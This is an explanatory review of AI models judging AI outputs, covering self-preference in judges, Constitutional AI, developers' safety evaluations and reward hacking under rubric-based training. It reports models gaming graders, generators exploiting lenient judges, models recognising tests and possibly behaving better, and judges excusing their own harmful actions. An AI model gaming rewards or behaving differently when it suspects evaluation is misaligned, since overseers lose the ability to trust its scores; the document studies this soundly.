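The effect was sometimes much larger. In another test, the researchers hid comments in the code files telling the model to write insecure code, and kept only the patches in which it complied. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 after leaking them itself. Large changes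 in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Giving the model more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias.

Simply telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference, typically less than half a point out of 10. The patch's place in the conversation mattered more, and its effect was largest when the model really had written the patch. Khullar and colleagues take this as a sign that models recognise their own answers in some way, although other evidence on self-recognition is mixed. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same two conversational arrangements, AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a self-checking system on stored examples from other models could therefore measure an AUROC of 0.99 and then deploy a system that performs at about 0.9.

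The bias didn't appear for every model and task. When the researchers inserted essays as if the models had written them, seven of the ten models judged the essays more harshly on average than in a new conversation. The tasks were also short, and the researchers didn't test sessions in which an agent works for hours and builds up a long history. Still, starting a new conversation for the rating is so easy that there is little reason to ask for it in the same one.

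### What a new conversation leaves in place

Shared weights may still do harm despite the AUROC of 0.99 in a new conversation, because AUROC measures only whether broken patches rank below working ones. A judge can rank them perfectly and still pass broken patches if its pass mark is too low. Results from other tasks are less reassuring. In the experiment by Pombal and colleagues, for example, GPT-5 had a 38% false-pass rate on its own code.

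*Verification Mirage* (2026) removed the shared context between answering and judging in a test on medical questions about images. Six models judged every answer in a fresh call, without being told which model had written it. They still tended to accept their own wrong answers too readily, and favoured their own answers more when wrong than when right. A general preference for their own writing can't fully explain this, but a gap in knowledge that affects both answering and judging could.

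Guey and Bougault (2026) found no sign that models defend their own work. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, they collected 85 drafts that broke an IFEval instruction and offered a correction that a program had confirmed. The model that wrote the draft, still in its original conversation, rejected the correction 15.3% of the time. A different model in a new conversation rejected it 20.4% of the time. The difference of −5.1 points has an interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so the study can't rule out a small effect in either direction. It used only four mid-range models, and some of the comparison models were stricter than others.

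Accepting a correction is also much easier than noticing that one is needed. In that experiment, a program had already found the defect, and the author only had to agree to the fix. If models usually accept valid corrections to their own work, a developer can leave the repairs to the generator and focus on finding defects.

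## Constitutional critique and developers' own safety evaluations

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without paying people to label harmful answers. They supplied 16 written principles to guide a model in revising its own answers, and had a model do most of the remaining work.

They began with a model trained only to be helpful, which complied with many harmful requests. The first stage has four steps:

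1. The model answers a prompt that tries to draw out harmful behaviour.
2. The model criticises its own answer under one principle, picked at random.
3. The model rewrites the answer to fix the faults it has named. It can then repeat the critique and the rewrite, up to four times in all, with a new principle each time.
4. The researchers fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

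In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers, A and B, to each prompt. A feedback model reads a principle and both answers, and says which answer fits the principle better. The label is the share of its probability that goes to A:

$$\text{label}_A = \frac{p(A)}{p(A)+p(B)}$$

A preference model learns from these labels and from human labels for helpfulness, and its scores become the reward in a final round of training.

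People wrote the principles, but the model interpreted them for each of more than 180,000 prompts in the first stage alone. Crowdworkers who compared the finished models found them less harmful than models trained on human harm labels. That is good evidence for the method overall, since the judges were people, but the principles the model misinterpreted can't be identified from an average. Bai and colleagues also noticed that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, though the rewrites were usually less harmful.

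### One misreading in three steps

Suppose a principle tells the model to choose the response that does the least harm, and the model takes "harm" to mean physical injury. A user asks how to track his wife's phone without her knowing, and the model gives instructions. When the model critiques its response, it finds no harm because nobody is physically injured. It suggests only a warmer tone, so the rewrite keeps the instructions.

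In the second stage, the feedback model compares an answer that gives instructions with one that refuses because of the wife's privacy. If it interprets "harm" the same way, it rates the two answers as equally harmful and chooses the one that does what the user asked. The instructions have then passed a critique, a rewrite and a comparison that all relied on the same interpretation of "harm". The person who wrote the principle with stalking in mind would call this a false pass, though a reader who didn't know that intent might call it an omission in the principle, which never mentions privacy.

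Picking principles at random gives some protection, because a later critique may use a principle that mentions illegal behaviour and catch what an earlier one missed. Human labellers make systematic mistakes too. Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers in Anthropic's earlier training rewarded evasive answers to harmful questions, and the models became evasive. Some newer methods go further than Constitutional AI and have the judging model write the principles as well.

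### The constitution in current use

Anthropic's current constitution is long and explains its reasons, and Anthropic uses it for both training and evaluation. When the company published the constitution in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a model released in May, describes the constitution's role in training as crucial.

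The card also reports how well Opus 4.8 follows the constitution. Anthropic chose 40 areas where the constitution prescribes something that a generic well-behaved model wouldn't do by default. An investigator model built about 25 conversations per area that forced the target model to choose between the prescribed behavior and the default. Claude Opus 4.7, the previous model, scored each of the roughly 1,000 transcripts from −3 to +3 on 15 dimensions, such as honesty and harm avoidance, with the relevant passages in its prompt. Opus 4.8 came first or tied for first on all 15.

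The document helps train the generator, supplies the criteria and guides the judge. If both Claude models had learned the same misreading of a passage, Opus 4.8 would act on that misreading and Opus 4.7 would score the result as good adherence.

### A company's rules, its model and its judge

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue that a company's model should at least satisfy the company's own rules when the company's model is the judge. They call this minimum test *three-way consistency*.

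The researchers took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-4.1 wrote scenarios and prompts to test each statement. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, or 2,360 in total, and checked a small random sample by hand. Sixteen models from six developers answered the prompts. Judges then decided, yes or no, whether each answer complied with the statement, using examples of compliance and violation.

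| Rules | Model and judge | Three-way consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution (2023 version) | Claude | 0.816 |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | GPT | 0.759 |
| Google's Sparrow rules | Gemini | 0.64 |

These figures aren't a fair ranking of the companies. The Sparrow rules date from 2022 and belong to a research chatbot that came before Gemini. The researchers also selected prompts to get a mix of compliant and non-compliant responses, and they used GPT-4.1 both to answer the prompts and to judge the responses. The selected prompts are therefore probably better matched to GPT-4.1's weaknesses than to Claude's.

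A low score is informative, because it means that the rules, the model or the judge has a fault. A high score is harder to interpret. If $c$ is the true share of compliant answers and the judge never fails a good one, then

$$\text{score} = c + (1-c)s$$

where $s$ is the judge's false-pass rate. A score of 0.82 could mean that 82% of answers comply and the judge makes no mistakes. It could equally mean that 70% comply and the judge passes 40% of the violations.

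Ahmed and colleagues found some evidence against the second possibility. When they averaged the verdicts of GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the scores stayed close to the three-way figures, so the companies' own judges weren't noticeably more lenient than the others. The comparison can't rule out errors that all three judges share.

One rule in OpenAI's document seems to have led the judges to make the same mistake. It tells the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. Several models responded to an emergency by explaining how to perform CPR, and the judges marked this as a violation. Ahmed and colleagues say the judges followed the narrow language and missed the spirit of the rule. The wording is at least as much to blame, since a careful person applying it literally might do the same. A developer who used these verdicts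 as a reward would teach the model to withhold CPR instructions.

### Rules that contradict each other

A specification can also contain two sensible rules that no response can satisfy together. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to have a model look for such conflicts in the specification's text.

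Suppose a user submits code that contains a syntax error and asks only for explanatory comments. OpenAI's Model Spec has one rule that the assistant should leave alone whatever the user didn't ask to change, and another that code meant for use should typically run without syntax errors. The assistant will break one of these rules whether or not it fixes the error.

To find such cases, Xie and colleagues split the Model Spec into 405 rules, each with a condition and a requirement. Rules at a higher level of authority override those below them, so only rules at the same level can truly conflict. Checking every pair would have taken more than 80,000 comparisons, so they grouped related rules into 32 sets. For each conflict it reported, the model had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules applied, and show that no exception elsewhere in the document resolved the conflict.

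The model reported 13 candidate conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five by hand, at about $11 per confirmed conflict. OpenAI's developers responded positively and began discussing the five internally.

Conflicts like these can stay hidden in an evaluation such as SpecEval. If the generator and the judge both favour leaving the code alone, the answer passes and nobody learns that the rules conflict. Xie and colleagues similarly point out that searching for disagreement between models misses any conflict that every model resolves the same way.

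Their method also separates the roles to some extent, because they used Anthropic's Claude Code to extract the rules from OpenAI's document. They first had to replace names such as OpenAI and GPT-4.1 with invented ones, because commercial models often refused to analyse the document in depth when the real names were left in. Nobody knows how many conflicts the document contains, so the share the method missed is unknown. The method also can't find a missing principle, because an absent rule doesn't contradict anything.

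### Models that write the safety tests

In some safety evaluations, models also invent the situations. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, present an open-source tool for this, published on Anthropic's alignment blog. A researcher describes a behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, and can add example transcripts. Bloom then works in four stages:

1. **Understanding.** A model expands the description into a detailed account of the behaviour, how it appears and why it matters.
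2. **Ideation.** A model writes scenarios meant to bring the behaviour out, including the simulated user and the target's instructions.
3. **Rollout.** A model plays the user and any tools while the target responds.
4. **Judgment.** A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and another model call summarises the whole set.

The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. For the four benchmarks released with the tool, Claude Opus 4.1 did all the evaluator's work, and the 16 tested models included other Claude models. The researcher's description and examples are the only criteria a person supplies. The evaluation can miss a behaviour by omission, if no scenario brings it out, or because the judge scores it too low.

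To test the judging stage, Gupta and colleagues hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated most strongly with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. OpenAI's o4-mini and open-weight GPT-oss-120B seemed less suitable as judges.

Claude models had an advantage because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying the failures of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. The 0.86 estimate is also imprecise, since with 40 transcripts its 95% interval runs from about 0.75 to 0.93. The results support using Opus 4.1 with these instructions, but they don't show that Claude models are better judges in general.

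The researchers also had judges score the same 50 transcripts five times. Claude models, especially Sonnet 4, rarely changed their scores, while GPT-5's scores varied a lot. A developer would reasonably prefer the more consistent judge, but a judge that misses the same problem every time also gives consistent scores.

In another test, which covered the whole process, Gupta and colleagues used instructions to give a Claude model ten unusual behaviours, one at a time, and hid those instructions from the evaluators. Bloom separated the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can measure a behaviour that someone has described, but it doesn't test whether the tool would detect one that nobody thought to describe.

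The choice of model affects what the scenarios uncover. One of the ten behaviours was growing increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. With the scenario writer and judge held fixed, most models used to run the conversations produced a gap of about 6 points between the altered and ordinary versions, but GPT-5 produced a gap of 1 point. A developer who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the behaviour was barely present. When the researchers asked for scenarios to test political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions, and Grok 4 wrote more questions that leaned towards the Democrats than any other model.

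### Telling the judge that Claude wrote it

Anthropic often has Claude models judge other Claude models, and it tests whether the judges are lenient toward Claude. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, describes the method. A small model in the Haiku class produces transcripts of an agent at work. In some of them, the agent does something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. The judge reads that the agent is either Claude or another company's model, then scores how safely the agent behaved. Because the transcripts are the same under both labels, any difference in the average score comes from the label.

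The test has four versions, depending on whether the grader is reminded that it is Claude and whether it can reason before scoring. Scores run from 0 to 10.

| Grader | Effect of the Claude label |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Measurable favouritism, especially with the reminder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Less than 0.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of the four versions |
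| Earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview | Less than 0.1 points, not significant |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Small but significant, at most 0.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not measurable |

These effects are small, and the name seems to have little influence on recent models. The test leaves out the more serious possibility that a judge overlooks mistakes it would have made itself. Anthropic used transcripts from a model that wasn't among the graders, so that the test wouldn't also measure whether graders recognise their own work. The patch experiments by Khullar and colleagues suggest that this omission matters, because the label alone had little effect compared with having written the patch.

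Averaging can also hide leniency in the cases where it is most harmful. If a fifth of the transcripts contained an unacceptable action, and the label raised the scores of those transcripts alone by one point, the average would rise by only 0.2.

### Who evaluated Opus 4.8

Claude models did much of the work in the alignment assessment of Opus 4.8:

| Task | Evaluator |
|---|---|
| Summarising and screening training transcripts | Opus 4.7 |
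| Running and scoring the behavioural audit | Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without safety training |
| Scoring adherence to the constitution | Opus 4.7 |
| Grading capability tests for deliberate underperformance | Mythos Preview |
| Reviewing a draft of the assessment | Mythos Preview |

The objection is that these evaluators may agree because of what Claude models have in common. In the behavioural audit, for example, the two investigator models generally agreed, and switching between them never reversed a significant difference between two tested models. This makes the results less likely to depend on one investigator's quirks, but two models with similar training could just as easily agree on a shared mistake.

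Anthropic accepts part of this objection. It says the constitution scores may inherit Opus 4.7's biases, and that a model that reasons like its grader may score well for reasons unrelated to the constitution. It doesn't think this explains much of Opus 4.8's good result, and cites the label test.

The label test is a weak answer. It found no significant bias in Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.7, which did the grading, showed a small but significant one. That bias matters little here, because the constitution evaluation compared only Claude models, and a preference for the Claude name would presumably help them all. However, the grader and the models it graded may still share reasoning, which the label test doesn't measure. In Anthropic's favour, Opus 4.7 also graded its own transcripts and scored Opus 4.8 at least as high on every dimension, so it wasn't simply ranking itself first.

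Anthropic has stronger replies elsewhere in the card. People wrote most of the audit's roughly 1,300 scenario descriptions, and experts spent over a hundred hours on the investigation, reading hundreds or thousands of transcripts. The evaluations also don't reuse prompts or detailed scenario designs from training. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests for sabotage of safety research and found no case of Opus 4.8 attempting it spontaneously.

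Evaluators from the same model family also found problems. Opus 4.7 reviewed the training transcripts and found more talk of graders and hidden tests than Anthropic had seen in earlier models. In about one training episode in a thousand, Opus 4.8 reasoned about what a grader would accept instead of what the task was meant to achieve. Mythos Preview, reviewing the draft, pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested whether the model games its training, and Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be desirable.

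So a model can find an omission in an evaluation of a related model. But Mythos Preview could read much of the staff's internal discussion, so it may have repeated a concern that someone had already raised. It also had to be told to avoid earlier reviews, because without that instruction it found the review of the Opus 4.7 assessment and produced a very similar one.

Using models to write the scenarios creates a separate problem, because the model being tested may recognise them as tests. Opus 4.8 easily distinguished fully simulated audit sessions from real ones, which Anthropic attributes to subtle clues in model-written text. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, even a perfect judge will overrate it. The problem may be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November.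 In 43% of its audit transcripts, a judge model concluded that awareness of a test had influenced a choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Models both read the internal evidence and scored it, so shared errors could affect these percentages too. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how far this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

### Graders from other companies

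The most direct check is to repeat an evaluation with another company's judge. Anthropic did this in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which tests whether models treat requests from opposite political sides equally. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the main results, and GPT-5 then graded a sample of the same responses. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Human graders agreed with one another only 85% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 slightly higher scores than either Claude model, so its grades showed no obvious favouritism towards Claude models.

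The 92% agreement is less impressive if most responses are even-handed, because two unrelated graders that each approve 90% of responses would agree 82% of the time by chance. GPT-5 also used Anthropic's definition of even-handedness, so both graders would pass any kind of bias that the definition leaves out.

The UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Meridian Labs ran a more independent check of Opus 4.8 with Petri, an open-source audit tool that Anthropic created and Meridian now maintains. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 conducted the conversations, starting from 346 scenario descriptions. Both models and Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored every transcript. Opus 4.8 had the best results of any publicly available model on nearly all six measures.

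With three judges, leniency in the Claude judge alone would affect the average only a third as much as if Claude were the sole judge. Favouritism by Claude is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. But Anthropic shows only the averages in the card, so readers can't tell whether GPT-5.5 and Gemini also put Opus 4.8 first.

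## Training on rewards from self-written criteria

When a developer uses a score only to evaluate a model, a missed defect makes the result look too good but leaves the model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the score becomes a reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat behaviour that scored highly. Training therefore pushes the generator towards defects that the criteria omit or the judge accepts.

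Training a generator on rewards from self-written criteria changes the share of its defects that go undetected, even if the evaluation stays the same. Suppose the generator's outputs contain 100 defects, 50 of each of two kinds. The evaluation catches 90% of the first kind and misses 90% of the second, so half of all defects go undetected. If training removes 40 defects of the first kind and none of the second, 60 remain and the evaluation misses 46 of them, or 77%. The outputs have improved overall, but the score is now a much worse guide to what is still wrong with them. The second kind may also become more common if such defects raise the reward.

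### One training step

In GRPO, a common training method, the generator writes several answers to the same prompt and the judge scores each one. Training then compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Answers with a positive $\hat{A}_i$, called the advantage, become more likely, and answers with a negative one become less likely.

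Suppose a user asks how to treat a sprained ankle. The rubric has five equally weighted criteria, which ask whether the answer mentions rest, ice, compression, raising the leg, and signs that call for a doctor. No criterion asks whether the answer's claims are true. The generator writes four answers (the numbers are invented):

| Answer | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
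| Short | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Medium, careful | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium, careless | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Long | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | +1.41 | 2 |

At first the generator writes each kind of answer a quarter of the time. After many such steps, it writes the long kind 40% of the time and the short kind 10%. The average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.72, and the average number of false claims rises from 0.75 to 1.05. The judge makes no mistakes, and the model doesn't need to understand the rubric or intend to exploit it.

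A lenient judge has a similar effect. If a criterion requires the answer to explain how tight a bandage should be, but the judge accepts any mention of a bandage, the model earns the reward without learning to explain this.

### Weak judges and incomplete rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured these two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with rubrics from an automated pipeline. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in half of the main runs and GPT-oss-120B in the other half. They compared each judge with a panel of stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that was not used in training. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 76% to 83% of verdicts, and GPT-oss-120B agreed on 92%.

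To isolate the effect of weak judging, the researchers had the panel apply the same rubrics to the same answers as the training judge. Every 25 steps, they calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as satisfied were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-oss-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

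The medical model trained on rewards from GPT-4o-mini did best on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The rewards kept rising almost to the end of training, so a developer who watched only them would have had no reason to stop.

GPT-5.4 helped to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In 36%, the judge credited an answer that met only part of the requirement. In 35%, it credited something the answer left unstated, and in 29% it accepted a loosely related point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-oss-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the weaknesses come from rubric judging itself and aren't specific to one model. Both judges come from OpenAI, though, so shared training could also explain the similarity.

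The panel compared the original medical model with the version trained with GPT-oss-120B, to isolate the effect of incomplete rubrics. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

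This may be because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. Such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalise something undesirable, or require the judge to check whether a claim is true, carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of satisfied criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first type and fell slightly for the second. This is the same pattern as in the ankle example, on a larger scale, although the evidence is correlational. Using a better judge reduced the drop in overall quality on medical questions from 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini to 0.95 with GPT-oss-120B.

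No human experts made the comparison, so the result may only reflect the panel's preference for shorter answers when it has no rubric. The HealthBench score, which uses physicians' criteria, kept rising under the stronger judge. But HealthBench also gives 76% of its weight to criteria that reward including something, so it too may favour long answers. Each setup also had only one training run.

The generator in these experiments didn't write its own criteria or judge its own answers, so separating the roles isn't enough to prevent reward hacking.

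Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured the probability it assigned to the same answers without the rubric. A small difference between the probabilities with and without the rubric means that the model has absorbed it. This measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's rubric scores in every main run, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. It can't reveal what the rubric omits, because it measures only how well the model has absorbed the rubric as written.

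A more direct remedy is to add prohibitions. In *Eat Your Precision* (2026), a model looks at the parts of an answer that earned no credit and writes criteria against any undesirable property it sees there. This lets it respond to padding that the generator has only just learned to produce. However, its instructions forbid criteria about the point a passage makes, so a false claim on the right topic could still go unpenalized.

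### Dropping criteria at random

If the rubric never changes, a trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves out a random part of each rubric at each step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored the model's answers to separate test questions, which came from HealthBench-Hard in the medical case. In the ordinary run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. On the training questions, the reward averaged 98% late in the run.

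The table shows averages for the same model over steps 400 to 600. The gap is GPT-4o-mini's score minus Claude's, in percentage points.

| Criteria dropped | Medical: Claude's score | Medical: gap | Science: Claude's score | Science: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.3 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.7 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 38.4 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropping half the criteria narrowed the gap by about 2 points on medical questions and 8 on science questions. But for the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the medical gap grew from 50.0 to 52.5 points. Much of the gap existed early in training because GPT-4o-mini is a lenient judge, and dropping criteria can't correct that.

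The main benefit of dropping criteria is a slower decline. Claude's best medical score was almost the same with half the criteria dropped (31.5%) as with none dropped (31.2%). A developer who stopped the ordinary run at its peak would have had a better model than the dropout run later produced on average. Finding that peak requires the outside judge, which costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini but is needed only for occasional tests.

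Dropout works less well when a rubric has redundant criteria. If two criteria require the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results when they dropped similar criteria together. Neither method adds criteria that the rubric lacks.

### Criteria that are too easy to meet

A generator that writes its own rubric can earn a high score by setting easy criteria. For the ankle question, it could require only that the answer discuss ankles and use clear language. Even a perfect judge would then give nearly every answer full marks.

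Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, tried to prevent this in a system where the model writes a rubric and then an answer in the same reply. The reward has three parts:

$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{reference}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{self}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}}$$

$R_{\text{reference}}$ measures how well the answer meets a rubric from an existing dataset, and $R_{\text{self}}$ measures how well it meets the model's own rubric. A separately trained judge scores the answer against both rubrics. $R_{\text{format}}$ is highest when the model writes exactly ten criteria and falls to zero at five or fifteen. Without the count in the format reward, the average number of criteria on EvalAgent, a set of open-ended tasks, fell from 8.3 to 4.5, and the share of expert-level criteria that the answers met fell from 50.1% to 45.6%.

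The count keeps the rubric from shrinking, but ten trivial criteria earn as much format reward as ten useful ones. The reference rubric scores only the answer, not the model's rubric, so it discourages trivial criteria only to the extent that writing a good rubric leads the model to write a better answer. To see whether the rubrics improved, Yu and colleagues gave them to a fixed judge and measured how often the judge picked the best answer on another benchmark.

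| Training reward | Instruction following | EvalAgent | Judge's accuracy with the model's rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference rubric only | 56.8 | 47.8 | 74.6 |
| Own rubric only | 57.2 | 43.0 | 68.1 |
| Both | 57.9 | 50.1 | 73.6 |

Before reinforcement learning, the judge was 71.7% accurate when using the model's rubrics. Training on the model's own rubric alone improved instruction following but made the rubrics worse for judging.

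Yu and colleagues conclude that a model can improve through self-supervision alone. The instruction-following results support this, but those prompts include many of the requirements, which the model can copy into its rubric. On EvalAgent, where many of the criteria aren't in the prompt, the model trained only on its own rubric did worst of the three. A self-written rubric therefore seems more useful for planning an answer than for judging whether it is good.

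The outside check is also not fully independent, because the reference rubrics come from OpenRubrics, a synthetic dataset, and the judge belongs to the same Qwen3 family as the generator. Training might not correct an omission that these models share.

Another option is to screen the criteria before using them. *EvoRubric* (2026) has a model reject new medical criteria that are trivial, repeat an existing one, reward length for its own sake, or can't be checked. For example, the criterion "Consult a doctor" counts as trivial unless the case makes it critical. Such a filter doesn't show whether any criteria are missing.

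### Judges that write their own principles

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes self-principled critique tuning, a method from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that trains a judge instead of a generator. The judge reads a question and several answers, writes principles that suit them, criticises the answers under those principles, and scores each from 1 to 10. Its reward depends on the dataset's labels, which come from outside the model. It earns +1 if it gives the highest score to the answer labelled as best, and −1 otherwise.

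An early experiment suggests that self-written principles help more when they are filtered against correct verdicts. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o's accuracy was 76.1% without principles, 75.9% with principles it wrote itself, and 77.8% when the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts. Gemma 2 27B, which DeepSeek later trained, went from 59.1% without principles to 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with the filtered ones. Because the filter used the correct verdicts, some of the gain may come from principles that hint at the right choice.

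The reward depends only on whether the judge picks the answer labelled as better. If the more accurate answer is also clearer, a judge that writes a principle about clarity and none about accuracy still earns the full reward. Training can therefore correct an omission only when the omission changes the verdict. The judge also sees the answers before it writes the principles, so it can address a mistake that nobody could have predicted, but it can also choose principles that justify the answer it already favours.

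Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, judges its own answers during training. According to the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), the model writes several responses to an open-ended prompt and then compares them in pairs. Moonshot supplies rubrics that express its values, rubrics meant to prevent reward hacking, and human-written rubrics for particular kinds of task. Some can be mandatory, but K2 may weigh the rubrics against its own "internal priors", so the model sets part of the standard.

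The critic has three outside anchors: the human-written rubrics, the preference data that Moonshot used to teach K2 to judge before reinforcement learning began, and results from tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and coding, which continually update the critic. Moonshot theorises that these updates also improve the critic's judgement of essays and advice, but the report's account of the method includes no test of this. A critic that gets better at spotting wrong sums won't necessarily notice that medical advice lacks a warning.

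### A judge that rewards itself

In *RECURSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration of self-reward going wrong, and of a partial fix. They trained a judge model to apply existing rubrics. For each case, the judge writes its reasoning and a yes or no for every criterion. A copy of the judge then checks the reasoning, and the copy's assessment is the only reward. After every training step, the copy receives the judge's new weights.

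In the first version, the checker also answered yes or no to a list of questions about the reasoning, and the reward was the share of yes answers. Because the judge and checker have the same weights, an update that makes the judge answer yes more often does the same to the checker. The researchers express the reward as

$$S = aU + bB + \varepsilon$$

where $U$ is the quality of the reasoning, $B$ is the tendency to answer yes, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If $b$ is large, training can raise $S$ through $B$ alone. In the second version, the checker gave a single score from 0 to 4, which weakened this link. The table shows the change between steps 10 and 100, with rewards converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

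| Checker's output | Reward | Judge's accuracy | Judge's share of yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.465 → 0.698 | 0.729 → 0.730 | 0.730 → 0.791 |
| Score from 0 to 4 | 0.484 → 0.656 | 0.724 → 0.787 | 0.707 → 0.695 |

The reward rose more in the version that learned nothing, so a developer who chose between the two by reward would have picked the wrong one.

The second version also went wrong eventually. Between about step 130 and step 200, accuracy on a set of hard criteria rose from 73.7% to 75.9%, but accuracy on complete rubrics fell from 95.3% to 89.7%. To decide when to stop, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues used 100 prompts with human-verified labels and calculated

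$$V = \frac{A + 2(1-e)}{3}$$

Here $A$ is the judge's accuracy and $e$ is the checker's average error as a fraction of its scale. At step 130, when the checker was at its best, $V$ was 0.742, which implies that $e$ was about 0.26, or about one point out of four.

The reward used no human labels, so the model did improve through its own assessments. But people had verified the labels used to decide when to stop training, and the judge did not write the rubrics. The experiment therefore shows how a model can reward its own leniency, but it does not test what would happen if the model could also leave out criteria.

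### Fixed and moving self-judges

When a model judges its own outputs, the judge can stay fixed while the generator learns, or it can change along with the generator. A fixed judge provides a stable target but gives the generator more time to find its weaknesses. Updating the judge during training may improve it, but the judge may also pick up the generator's new errors.

Liu, Zhuang and colleagues compared their moving checker with a frozen copy of the original model and with a separate, larger model. Each cell shows the result at the best checkpoint, then at the end of training.

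| Checker | Hard criteria | RubricBench | HealthBench | Summaries (correlation with people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.8 | 76.0 | 82.5 | 0.422 |
| Moving copy | 73.7 / 75.9 | 79.1 / 77.8 | 85.9 / 82.9 | 0.441 / 0.345 |
| Frozen copy | 62.7 / 61.3 | 76.5 / 77.8 | 85.0 / 76.0 | 0.442 / 0.454 |
| Separate larger model | 73.1 / 72.4 | 79.9 / 79.4 | 79.8 / 79.7 | 0.471 / 0.459 |

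They call the moving checker indispensable, which goes too far. It did much better than the frozen copy on hard criteria, but the separate model did better on RubricBench and on summaries, and the separate model's results changed little by the end. The moving checker's result on summaries ended well below where it started. Training with a moving self-judge can evidently work better than training with a frozen one, but a developer has to know when to stop.

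A second comparison is inconclusive. In *What Is Missing*, Stranges and Yang (2026) trained Llama 3 8B with a judge that described what each answer lacked. The trained model beat the original in 52.0% of comparisons when the judge was a fixed copy of the model, 51.3% when it was a copy updated during training, and 49.9% when the judge chose at random. None of the differences was statistically significant.

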